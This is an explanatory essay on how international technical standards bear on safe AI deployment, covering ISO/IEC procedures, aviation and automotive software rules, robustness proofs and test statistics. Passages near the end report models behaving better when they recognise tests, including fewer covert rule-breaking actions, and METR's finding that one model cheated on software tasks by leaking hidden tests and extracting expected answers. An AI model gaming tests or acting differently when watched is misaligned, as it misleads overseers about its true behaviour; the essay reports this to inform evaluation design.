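# Do international technical standards help or hinder the safe deployment of AI?

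## What technical standards are and how they reach a deployed AI system

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on terms, tests, procedures or requirements for common use. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, the protocol a laptop uses to join a Wi-Fi network and the safety rules for medical equipment. Since the late 2010s, several international bodies have been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it, so its effect on the safety of an AI system in use depends on both its content and the laws, contracts and customers that lead a developer to adopt it.

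Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an interview study with 50 experts on AI standards, adopts the definition of a standard in ISO/IEC Guide 2. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish this vocabulary jointly. Under Guide 2, a document counts as a standard only if it rests on consensus and a recognised body has approved it. It must set out rules, guidance or features that people can apply again and again to an activity or to what the activity produces, and its aim must be "the optimum degree of order in a given context".

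Consensus and recognition are the hardest requirements to meet. No single company can issue a standard in this sense, and the body that approves it must have standing with governments and trading partners. Many common practices in AI meet neither requirement. For example, many developers build their systems with the software libraries TensorFlow or PyTorch. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) counts these libraries as standards in a looser sense, known as de facto standards, because they spread through the market rather than through a committee.

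### Four kinds of standard

A terminology standard sets out what words mean. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines basic AI concepts, including bias and fairness, so that regulators and developers mean the same thing by the same word.

A test-method standard specifies how to measure a property. ISO/IEC TS 4213, also published in 2022, does this for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. For example, a spam filter that lets every message through is 99 percent accurate on a mailbox where one message in a hundred is spam. Without an agreed way to choose the measure and the test data, its maker could advertise that figure.

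A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, such as who is responsible for risks and what records staff keep, but not for how its products behave. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI.

An interface standard lets separate systems work together. For example, ITU-T Y.3176, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), helps operators build AI into their networks. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) saw little demand for more AI interface standards, because one company's model seldom had to fit another's in the way that railway tracks must share a gauge for a route to be usable. Most drafting effort had gone into documents meant to make AI safer or fairer, or to help companies satisfy several countries' rules at once.

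### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. About 40 countries are voting members and about 25 more are observers. Its working groups cover terminology, data, trustworthiness, uses of AI and computing methods. It also shares groups with related committees, one on testing AI systems and one on functional safety, which means keeping the risk from malfunctions tolerable.

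Its European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 writes standards that support the EU's AI Act, including EN 18286 on quality management. Many of its texts derive from ISO/IEC documents. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own series of AI standards, but Cihon judged SC 42 more influential because governments participate more in ISO and IEC and cite their standards in regulation.

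The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* contain the procedure. The 2026 edition gives the two organisations a single rulebook for the first time, and ISO (2026), in a letter to its members, set 5 October 2026 as the date of its entry into force. The members are national bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution. In each committee a national body chooses whether to be a participating member, with a duty to vote, or an observer. ISO/IEC (2026) divide the work into these stages:

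| Stage | Document | What it takes to move on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A committee decision to go ahead with a proposal | At most 24 months |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | No fixed period |
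| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus among the participating members | 8 to 16 weeks of comment on each draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week ballot |
| Approval | Final draft | The same two thresholds | 6-week ballot |
| Publication | International Standard | Correction of remaining errors | Within 6 weeks |

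A project in a committee as large as SC 42 can start only if at least five of the members that vote for it also name experts to do the work. These experts write the working draft in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries. Countries first state their positions on the committee draft, which is circulated for comment, more than once if necessary, until the chair judges that there is consensus.

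Consensus here means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important group, after an attempt to reconcile conflicting views. It does not require unanimity. Under ISO/IEC rules, even sustained opposition does not give a right of veto. The chair must try in good faith to resolve it, but may record it and proceed.

At the enquiry stage every national body may vote, including those that took no part in the committee. Suppose that 36 participating members vote, 24 for and 12 against. This meets the requirement that two-thirds of participating members vote in favour. But the 12 negative votes are a third of the total, so the draft fails unless at least 12 other countries vote in favour and bring the negative share down to a quarter. If only participating members vote, a draft needs the support of three-quarters of them. Abstentions do not count, nor do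 negative votes without technical comments. A draft that passes and needs no technical change can go straight to publication. Otherwise the experts revise it and it goes to a last ballot, after which nobody may alter the technical content.

The default periods for ballots and comments add up to 38 weeks. Drafting, answering comments and editing take the rest of the time. The central office now cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage 36 months after it entered the work programme, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. Cihon listed SC 42's terminology standard as a working draft in January 2019, and it appeared in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and the committee has since begun adding terms for the newer systems.

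After publication, the committee must keep the standard under review. According to ISO, a "stability date" will replace periodic reviews from May 2027. The committee will choose a year based on how mature the subject is, and users can expect the standard to stay unchanged until then. For a first edition, the date can be no more than five years ahead. Before the date passes, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. If confirmed, it may stand for up to 12 more years. The committee can also start a revision at any time before the date.

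The rules provide lighter documents for subjects that are not ready for a full standard. A committee can study an emerging technology as a preliminary work item without promising a result. While a subject is still developing, the committee can publish a Technical Specification, which skips the enquiry ballot. The classifier document is one of these, as the TS in its name indicates. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need, passes by simple majority and lasts at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A Technical Report provides information only and contains no requirements.

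### How a voluntary document comes to bind a developer

Some standards need no enforcement. Cihon, drawing on a distinction made by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, gives the telephone as an example. A phone is more useful the more other phones it can reach, so every maker gains from a common protocol and has no reason to leave it once it exists. Pollution instead creates what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A factory pays for its filter but its neighbours get the clean air, so each firm does best by not fitting one, even where all the firms would be better off if everyone did.

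With most AI safety standards, the developer pays for the testing, but much of the harm from a faulty system falls on other people. These standards therefore change what developers do only to the extent that someone outside the standards committee rewards or requires their use.

A standard reaches a deployed AI system most directly through law. A statute can make a standard compulsory by citing it, a practice that Roberts and Ziosi describe as widespread because it spares regulators from writing the technical detail themselves. In the EU's softer version, the European Commission requests a harmonised standard to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Developers can comply in another way, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements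 without that presumption.

Trade rules push national laws towards international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a state that regulates a product must use international standards where they exist and are effective and appropriate. This pressure is limited because the agreement doesn't require states to regulate, and it permits departures for urgent problems of safety, health or national security. Cihon adds that few disputes under the agreement have been resolved successfully, and that scholars disagree on whether it covers purely digital goods.

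Governments also use standards when they buy. Public buyers in the EU must draw on European or international standards where these exist. The US Department of Defense uses, among others, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a standard on engineering a system over its whole life. A project's manager decides whether the standard suits the project and removes the parts that do not apply. The department then cites the standard in the request for bids and the contract, and judges the supplier's work against it, so in practice the standard is no longer voluntary for that supplier.

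Private contracts can do the same. A large company that requires its suppliers to meet a standard may change practices throughout its supply chain. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will have as much effect in AI as elsewhere, because the buyers of a general-purpose model are spread across many industries and no single buyer has much influence.

Certification gives buyers something definite to ask for, because an outside body checks the supplier and states in writing that it meets the requirements. Cihon's example is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, which had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017. The whole process could cost more than $100,000 per facility, so this is good evidence that firms will pay for a voluntary standard when the certificate earns them credit with customers and regulators. The number of certifications does not measure pollution, though,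 and Cihon grants that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems.

Liability and insurance can also give developers a reason to comply with standards. After an injury, a developer can offer compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, and an insurer can take compliance into account when it sets the premium. A joint submission by FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI to the US standards agency NIST lists deference by the courts and insurance among the motives for adopting standards. The support for this route looks thinner than for the others. Cihon relies mainly on a master's thesis he co-wrote about cybersecurity certification for the claim that standards protect firms in court and lower their premiums.

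Few AI standards have so far come into general use through these routes. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said companies had begun to apply ISO/IEC 42001, but described it as an exception. Part of the reason is that industry groups and government institutes publish guidance and benchmarks that do much the same job. The routes also fit deployed systems much better than the research that precedes them, because market demand for standards weakens with distance from a sale. A customer can insist on a standard for a finished product, but nobody buys a laboratory's internal experiment. FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI conclude that observed market demand probably understates the need for standards in safety research.

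### Neural networks and their code

Apart from the examples, nothing in this account so far is specific to AI. The difference comes from neural networks, the technique behind most current AI systems. A neural network is a long calculation in layers. An input, such as a sentence or a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer gives the answer, which in a language model is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Programmers write the code for these calculations, but they do not write the weights, of which a large model has billions. A training procedure usually starts with random weights, compares the network's answers with examples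 and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a very large number of times.

An inspector can read a conventional loan-decision program and find the line that turns down applicants below a certain income. A neural network that makes the same decisions has no such line. With different weights, the same code would turn down different people, so an update can change what the system does without changing the code. Networks are opaque in the sense that nobody can derive their behaviour from reading their code and weights. Inspectors learn about it mostly by running the system and recording what it does.

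### What "help" and "hinder" mean

A standard helps the safe deployment of AI if deployed systems cause less harm with it than they would without it, and hinders if they cause more. Deployment here includes releasing a system and later updating and monitoring it. A mediocre test helps if developers would otherwise have used no test, but hinders if it replaces a better one that a company was about to use. Wide adoption does not show that a standard helps, because the standard may only describe what firms were already doing. Nobody can observe the same system both with and without a standard, so the evidence has to come from imperfect substitutes: comparisons between firms that adopted a standard and firms that did not, comparisons of practice before and after, or older industries with a longer record.

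Those who expect standards to help think that opaque systems need common tests more than other products do. Cihon argues that standards can spread good practice, such as checks for robustness and bias or designs that fail safely. Agreeing on a standard can also build trust between rival laboratories and states, because a modest first agreement gives them something to extend, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did for the Montreal Protocol. The Future of Humanity Institute, in its summary of Cihon's report, adds that common standards could let laboratories share information about threats and remedies without opening up completely. Common rules also make development more efficient. Cihon admits that this might worry people who fear a race between developers, but answers that safety standards and trust between developers can work against such a race.

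He wrote in April 2019, when SC 42 had few projects, all at an early stage. He therefore argues from precedents in environmental management, cybersecurity and functional safety, and he presents standards as one tool among several.

Opponents can accept those precedents and still hold that much of AI practice is too young to standardise. One of ISO and IEC's own principles lends some support to this view. *Standard*, a page from the Croatian standards body HZN, gives the Guide 2 definition with a note that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". ISO (1976) included this principle in the definition itself. Where results have not yet consolidated, a committee may have little to write down except current habit, and developers may then keep to that habit because leaving it has become costly, which economists call lock-in.

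Roberts and Ziosi share some of this worry but don't reject standards for AI. They think the international bodies should handle well-established problems and partner with newer, faster institutions, which would write the detailed technical specifications at the leading edge. On their view, whether a standard helps or hinders safe deployment can depend on how settled its subject was when the committee began writing.

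## Why opaque neural networks strengthen the case for agreed tests

Engineers usually show that software is safe by writing down what it must do, tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and testing that code. Nobody can trace requirements through an opaque neural network, so buyers and regulators depend on tests of its behaviour. If every seller chooses its own tests, buyers cannot compare the results and have little reason to trust them. Supporters of common standards conclude that developers, buyers and regulators should agree on the tests.

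Aviation and car manufacturing offer evidence on the first half of this argument, because both had detailed software standards before they started using neural networks.

### Code coverage in aviation

DO-178C is the foundational standard for aircraft software. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Higher levels have more objectives. Developers must keep a trace in both directions between requirements, code and tests. An inspector can follow it forwards to confirm that developers have implemented and tested every requirement, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement and might do something nobody asked for.

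Developers also have to examine the tests themselves. They first check that every requirement has a test, then measure how much of the code those tests run. As *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains, code that the tests never reach points to a missing requirement or to behaviour that nobody specified.

Some measures of this coverage are stricter than others. Consider a program that sounds a warning when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. A single test in which the warning sounds may run every statement. Branch coverage also needs a test in which the warning stays silent, for example with the aircraft high and its gear down. The program would pass both tests even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires for the most critical software, needs tests showing that each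 condition can change the outcome by itself. The tester must then also try a low aircraft with its gear down and a high one with its gear up, and either test would expose the mistake.

These measures reveal almost nothing about a neural network, because its code does the same arithmetic for every input and nearly every line runs each time. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that in most of the networks tested, one randomly picked input ran 100 percent of the code but raised the output of fewer than 10 percent of the network's units above a set threshold.

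Pei and colleagues then altered inputs until several networks trained for the same task disagreed, which indicates that at least one was wrong. They found thousands of errors across 15 networks. One network, built for Nvidia's self-driving platform, correctly steered left at a bend. When the researchers slightly darkened the picture, it steered right, towards the guardrail, though a coverage report would have looked the same for both pictures.

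Applying MC/DC to the units of a network does not solve the problem. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) points out that full coverage is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function the units apply. A smooth function such as tanh contains no decision to cover. A function that turns negative sums into zero makes every unit a two-way branch, so a network with 1,000 units has up to 2 to the power of 1,000 combinations to test. Pei and colleagues proposed counting activated units instead, but *Quantitative Projection Coverage* questions whether measures of internal structure bring much direct benefit when nobody can establish what an individual unit means. Researchers agreed that MC/DC did not work for neural networks well before they agreed on a replacement.

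Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reviewed each objective in DO-178C. They judged its traceability objectives "not achievable" for a trained network, and its code-coverage objectives achievable but unrepresentative. They still found a way to comply at level D, the lowest level with any objectives. The software team receives the trained network as if it were a detailed set of requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for detailed requirements at level D, so the missing traceability does not violate the standard.

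*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extended this approach to level C, for a network that recognises airport signs. Of the 23 objectives in the analysis, the developers met 14 directly and four by testing the network model instead of the executable code. They justified the remaining five through the design of the surrounding system, which has to keep the network's errors from becoming dangerous. The older standard can therefore still be used in some cases. But this worked partly because the lower levels demand less, so it is weak evidence about software whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

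### Methods that do not carry over to machine learning in cars

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) carried out a similar exercise for road vehicles in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for cars, and the software part of its first edition, from 2011, specified 75 development techniques. Of these, 34 applied to individual units of software, where Salay and colleagues thought machine learning could be used. About 40 percent of the 34, or roughly 14 techniques, did not apply to machine learning at all. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several things has no counterpart in a trained network.

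Other techniques carried over unchanged, mainly those that don't depend on how a component works inside, such as testing values at the edges of the permitted range. Some needed adapting. For instance, programmers can walk through a colleague's code line by line, but they can't do the same with a list of weights. The 40 percent figure covers only the unit-level techniques in an edition that ISO has since replaced, so it measures the gap at that time and doesn't apply to the standard as a whole.

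Salay and colleagues also identified a problem that better techniques would not remove. ISO 26262 assumed that engineers could fully specify what a component should do before they built it. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, which is why engineers use examples and machine learning instead. The training set takes the place of the specification, but it is always incomplete, and dangerous situations are often rare in it. Engineers can still write partial rules, such as treating any reported pedestrian more than nine feet tall as a false alarm.

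A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 and proposed changes and additions. It described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "still in its infancy".

### Why the tests should be common ones

These findings show why buyers and regulators must rely on tests of behaviour. A separate reason to make those tests common is that sellers who choose their own can gain by choosing easy ones. Suppose one company tests its pedestrian detector on adults in daylight and reports 99.5 percent accuracy. A rival includes children, wheelchair users and pictures taken at dusk, and reports 97 percent. A buyer who compares the two figures may pick the worse detector, and losing sales this way discourages the rival from testing carefully. A common test removes this penalty. *The Role of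 AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) likewise lists a comparable baseline for evaluations among the main contributions that standards could make to the safety of advanced AI.

A large buyer, such as a car manufacturer that buys a million cameras, can test products itself and doesn't need a standard. This works much less well for a hospital or a town council, which would have to hire specialists to repeat work that other buyers have already done. Regulators are in a similar position when they have to treat many developers alike.

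Once the questions in a common test are public, developers can train their systems on them, which raises scores without making the systems safer. Private tests are less exposed to this problem. A test-method standard can limit it by specifying how an independent tester should draw new cases, instead of publishing the cases themselves. The standard also has to specify how to mark the answers, since two scoring rules can rank the same systems differently.

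### What standards bodies have added since 2017

Standards bodies have responded to the gaps in the older rules, but mostly with documents that carry less weight than a full standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three situations: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. It divides the work into creating, validating and running a model, and gives guidance on deriving acceptance criteria. It does not prescribe a single method and, as a Technical Report, sets no requirements. According to Nemko, a certification company, it will serve as a foundation for a Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

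For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, addresses the risk that a vehicle behaves dangerously because an AI component's output is not good enough. A network can misread a scene even when all its hardware and code work as designed. The document describes properties that developers can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. According to its stated scope, it focuses on machine learning in general rather than the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. ISO published it as a Publicly Available Specification and by February 2026, 14 months later, had already moved it to the stage that marks a document for revision.

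Aviation has gone furthest in describing what should replace the trace from requirement to code. A March 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls the replacement "learning assurance", meaning the planned actions by which a developer shows, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data, and remain robust. The evidence shifts from the code to the data and the training. It covers whether the data are correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and how the trained model performs on separate data.

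EASA acknowledges that it has no agreed way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. For networks trained on labelled examples, it will therefore at first refuse applications that place machine learning at the two most critical levels. For systems that learn from unlabelled data, where the methods are less mature, it will accept only the least critical of the levels that carry objectives.

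EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on a third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), which adds operations with no human user present and reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

The matching industry standard has taken longer. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. It began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analysed why the industry could not rely on its existing standards. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the resulting standard, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. After seven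 years, an industry with strong regulators and long experience of safety engineering has a shared account of the evidence it wants but no finished standard for producing it.

### Measuring robustness

Robustness is one property of neural networks that has a precise definition and its own series of standards, ISO/IEC 24029. The first part, published in 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing robustness. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove a property mathematically instead of testing a sample of cases.

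The basic property is local robustness. Let f be a classifier, x an input such as a photograph, and ε (epsilon) a small distance. The classifier is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. If distance is measured as the largest change in any pixel's brightness, a network that recognises a stop sign in a photograph is locally robust there if no combination of brightness changes of up to ε per pixel changes its answer.

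Testing alone cannot establish this, because a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 3 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with 4,772 digits, if each pixel may stay the same or move one step lighter or darker. A formal method deals with all of them at once by calculating with ranges. Suppose a unit multiplies a pixel of value 0.5 by 2 and a pixel of value 0.3 by −1, then adds the results. If ε is 0.1, the first pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4, so the sum must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. The program carries such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for any other answer, the program has proved local robustness for that photograph. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the values the network can actually reach.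 They tend to widen with each layer, which makes large networks hard to verify.

A proof of local robustness would mean the same thing in any laboratory, as supporters of agreed tests hope. But it covers very little of what people mean by safety. A classifier that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust but useless. The proof also applies only to the chosen photographs and the chosen ε. If darkening the road scene in the Nvidia example changed the pixels by more than ε, a proof for the original picture would not have covered the error. The difficulty is greater with language, because adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but should reverse the response.

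### How much a clean test record proves

When testers cannot prove how a system will behave, they run it many times and count the failures. If each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of real use, and the system fails each one with probability p, then the probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with n straight passes at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. When n is large, that value is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

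After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than about 1 percent of the time. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 4.7 million trials.

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. This is true of any software, opaque or not, and it helps explain why aviation came to rely so heavily on traces and disciplined development. With a neural network, engineers lose much of that evidence and have to rely more on tests.

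The calculation also shows how a seller who controls the test can produce a misleading result. A system that fails 3 percent of the time has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. If its maker runs 20 different sets of 100 trials, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one set will finish without a failure, and the maker can publish only that one. A rule that fixes the procedure in advance and requires every result to be reported would prevent this, even if experts disagreed about which trials were best.

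Trials are a reliable guide to safety only if they match real use. Suppose one journey in a thousand involves a kind of roadworks that is missing from the test, and the car always fails there. Its true failure rate is at least one in a thousand, even after 3 million trials without a failure. EASA therefore wants developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. It is harder to keep tests matched to real use when robots continue learning after release. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that high autonomy and continuous learning strain existing methods of safety testing, but still recommend mandatory testing and certification.

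### Whether valid tests exist

Buyers and regulators need agreed tests because neural networks are opaque, but that need does not mean a valid test exists. The need may be greatest in the areas where the science is weakest. If the agreed test were invalid, buyers would be comparing numbers that have little to do with safety.

Recent work on language models strengthens this objection. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the leading models, scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92.

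A model's ability to recognise a test is harmful mainly if it changes how the model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that it has a causal effect on covert actions, such as breaking a rule and concealing it. Models took fewer of these actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

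This violates the assumption behind the 3/n rule. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, 3 million trials without a failure put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but provide little evidence about its failure rate elsewhere. Standardisation could make the problem worse, because a fixed format is easier to recognise. Testers can reduce it by building trials from records of real use and changing them often. They would then need to measure how well a model can tell those trials from ordinary use, and a standard could require them to publish that measurement with the test score.

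Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal calculations mean, might one day restore part of the missing trace. It has made progress but is still far from a method for routine inspection. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which one of Anthropic's models reached particular answers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but an inspector needs assurance about prompts that nobody has tried.

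Experts disagree on how ready AI testing is for standardisation. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* describes a 2024 plan by the US standards agency NIST. The plan put interpretability among the topics that need more basic research, but listed shared practices for testing and evaluating AI as both urgent and ready for standardisation. Hallensleben (2025), who chaired the European committee JTC 21, was more cautious about systems that produce text and images. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, he named test methods for such systems only as a possible future topic, because the technology was not yet as stable as standards usually require.

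The two positions are compatible if we read NIST's judgement as being about how testers work and Hallensleben's as being about what they measure. Testers can already agree to fix their procedure in advance, report the number of trials and every failure, identify the exact version tested and describe the conditions covered. They can do this without agreeing on a single score for safety. These practices would allow outsiders to see when a test was poor, though they would not make a poor test valid.

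### Rules for what testing cannot settle

Supporters of standards also argue that a committee can standardise how developers build, release and monitor a system even where nobody can test its behaviour fully. Much of this needs no new science. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that aviation's existing rules for planning, quality assurance and version tracking apply to machine learning at every level of criticality. Version records are particularly useful for neural networks because a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. Without such records, a developer could attach last year's result to this year's model. However, an auditor can more easily confirm that these records exist than establish that they prevent harm.

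Standards can also require designs that tolerate a network's errors. Salay and colleagues recommended using several pedestrian detectors with different models and training data, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. If each of two detectors misses one pedestrian in a thousand and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But fog may cause both to fail at once, so the gain can be much smaller. They also suggested a "safety envelope", a set of known safe actions from which the network may choose. A conventional program can enforce the envelope, and engineers can trace and test that program with established methods. An envelope is much easier to define for a vehicle's speed or a robot arm's reach than for the advice a chatbot gives.

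Staged release, in which a developer offers a system to a few users before the rest, addresses the gap between testing and use. If 10,000 users each make 30 requests a week, ten weeks provide 3 million trials under real conditions, where the model has no test to recognise. The 3/n rule then applies to those users and their requests, as long as someone notices the failures. If monitoring catches only half of them, a record with no observed failures supports an upper bound of only 6/n on the failure rate. The count restarts when the developer updates the weights, which is a reason to release updates in stages too.

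Monitoring has to continue after the full release because the conditions of use change. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, shifts in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. Such answers can accompany test results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

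Unlike laboratory testing, staged release exposes real people to failures. A system that fails once in a million requests will probably fail about three times in 3 million. That may be acceptable for wrong restaurant bookings, but not for crashes or irreversible attacks on a power grid. When the harm is that severe, developers cannot wait for failures to learn the failure rate, and the remaining option is to limit where the system may operate. EASA set such a limit when it initially refused to accept machine learning at the most critical levels, and a regulator can apply this rule without knowing how the network works.

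## Whether common terms and tests help developers work together

Developers could use common standards with one another as well as with buyers and regulators. A laboratory that wants to learn from a rival's failure, or compare its model with a rival's, has to know what the rival's terms and numbers mean. Shared terms, comparable measurements and a common incident report form could all help. Supporters also claim that common rules build trust between laboratories and so reduce the pressure to race. Good evidence supports the claim that common rules make results easier to compare, but the claim about trust still rests mostly on argument.

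### Shared terms

SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, gives developers a common vocabulary for basic AI concepts. Kshitij Bathla of the Bureau of Indian Standards described the committee's work at a February 2026 panel in India, which is transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). He said the committee began by defining AI, went on to generative AI and was now discussing agents, which are systems that act for a user, for example by running code or sending messages. To show why definitions matter, he gave the example of a washing machine whose maker says it contains AI. Nobody can check that claim without an agreed distinction between AI and ordinary programmed logic.

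Loose terms cause more trouble in reports about safety. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably. If one laboratory uses "ten harms" to mean ten dangerous answers in a test, and another uses it to mean ten injured people, nobody can compare the two figures.

Even with agreed definitions, developers can describe their systems in different ways. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a "nutrition label" for AI, a file in a fixed format that lists a system's bias measurements, energy use and data sources so that software could read and compare the entries. The proposal is modelled on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that US government buyers turned into a common requirement. Developers would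 have to report at least one fairness measure for the whole system and one for subgroups, but could choose which measures to use.

Shared terms can hide disagreement about values. Suppose a bank's system assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 60 people would repay and in the second 30 would, and the system approves exactly those people. It makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds, a measure that requires the same error rates in both groups. But it approves the second group half as often as the first, so it does badly on disparate impact, which compares approval rates. Two developers could both call their systems fair and mean incompatible things. Separate names for the two measures would expose the disagreement, but would not settle which measure the bank should use.

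### Three time horizons for one model

Numbers can be as ambiguous as words. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR summarises a model's ability on software tasks as a time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's length by estimating how long the task takes a skilled person, then finds the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer.

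METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

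| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates are so far apart partly because the test has few very long tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so scoring a few runs differently can change the estimate a lot. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

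Scoring cheating as failure estimates how far the model gets by permitted means. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as success instead estimates how often the model reaches its goal by any means, which may be more useful to someone worried about a model that ignores its limits.

If two laboratories used these two rules without saying so, their figures for the same model could differ by a factor of more than 20. A test-method standard could prevent this by fixing the rule or by requiring all three figures, which METR published anyway. The figures would then be comparable but not reliable. METR did not consider any of the three robust, and it believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

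### One model and two harnesses

Scores can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model remembers between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

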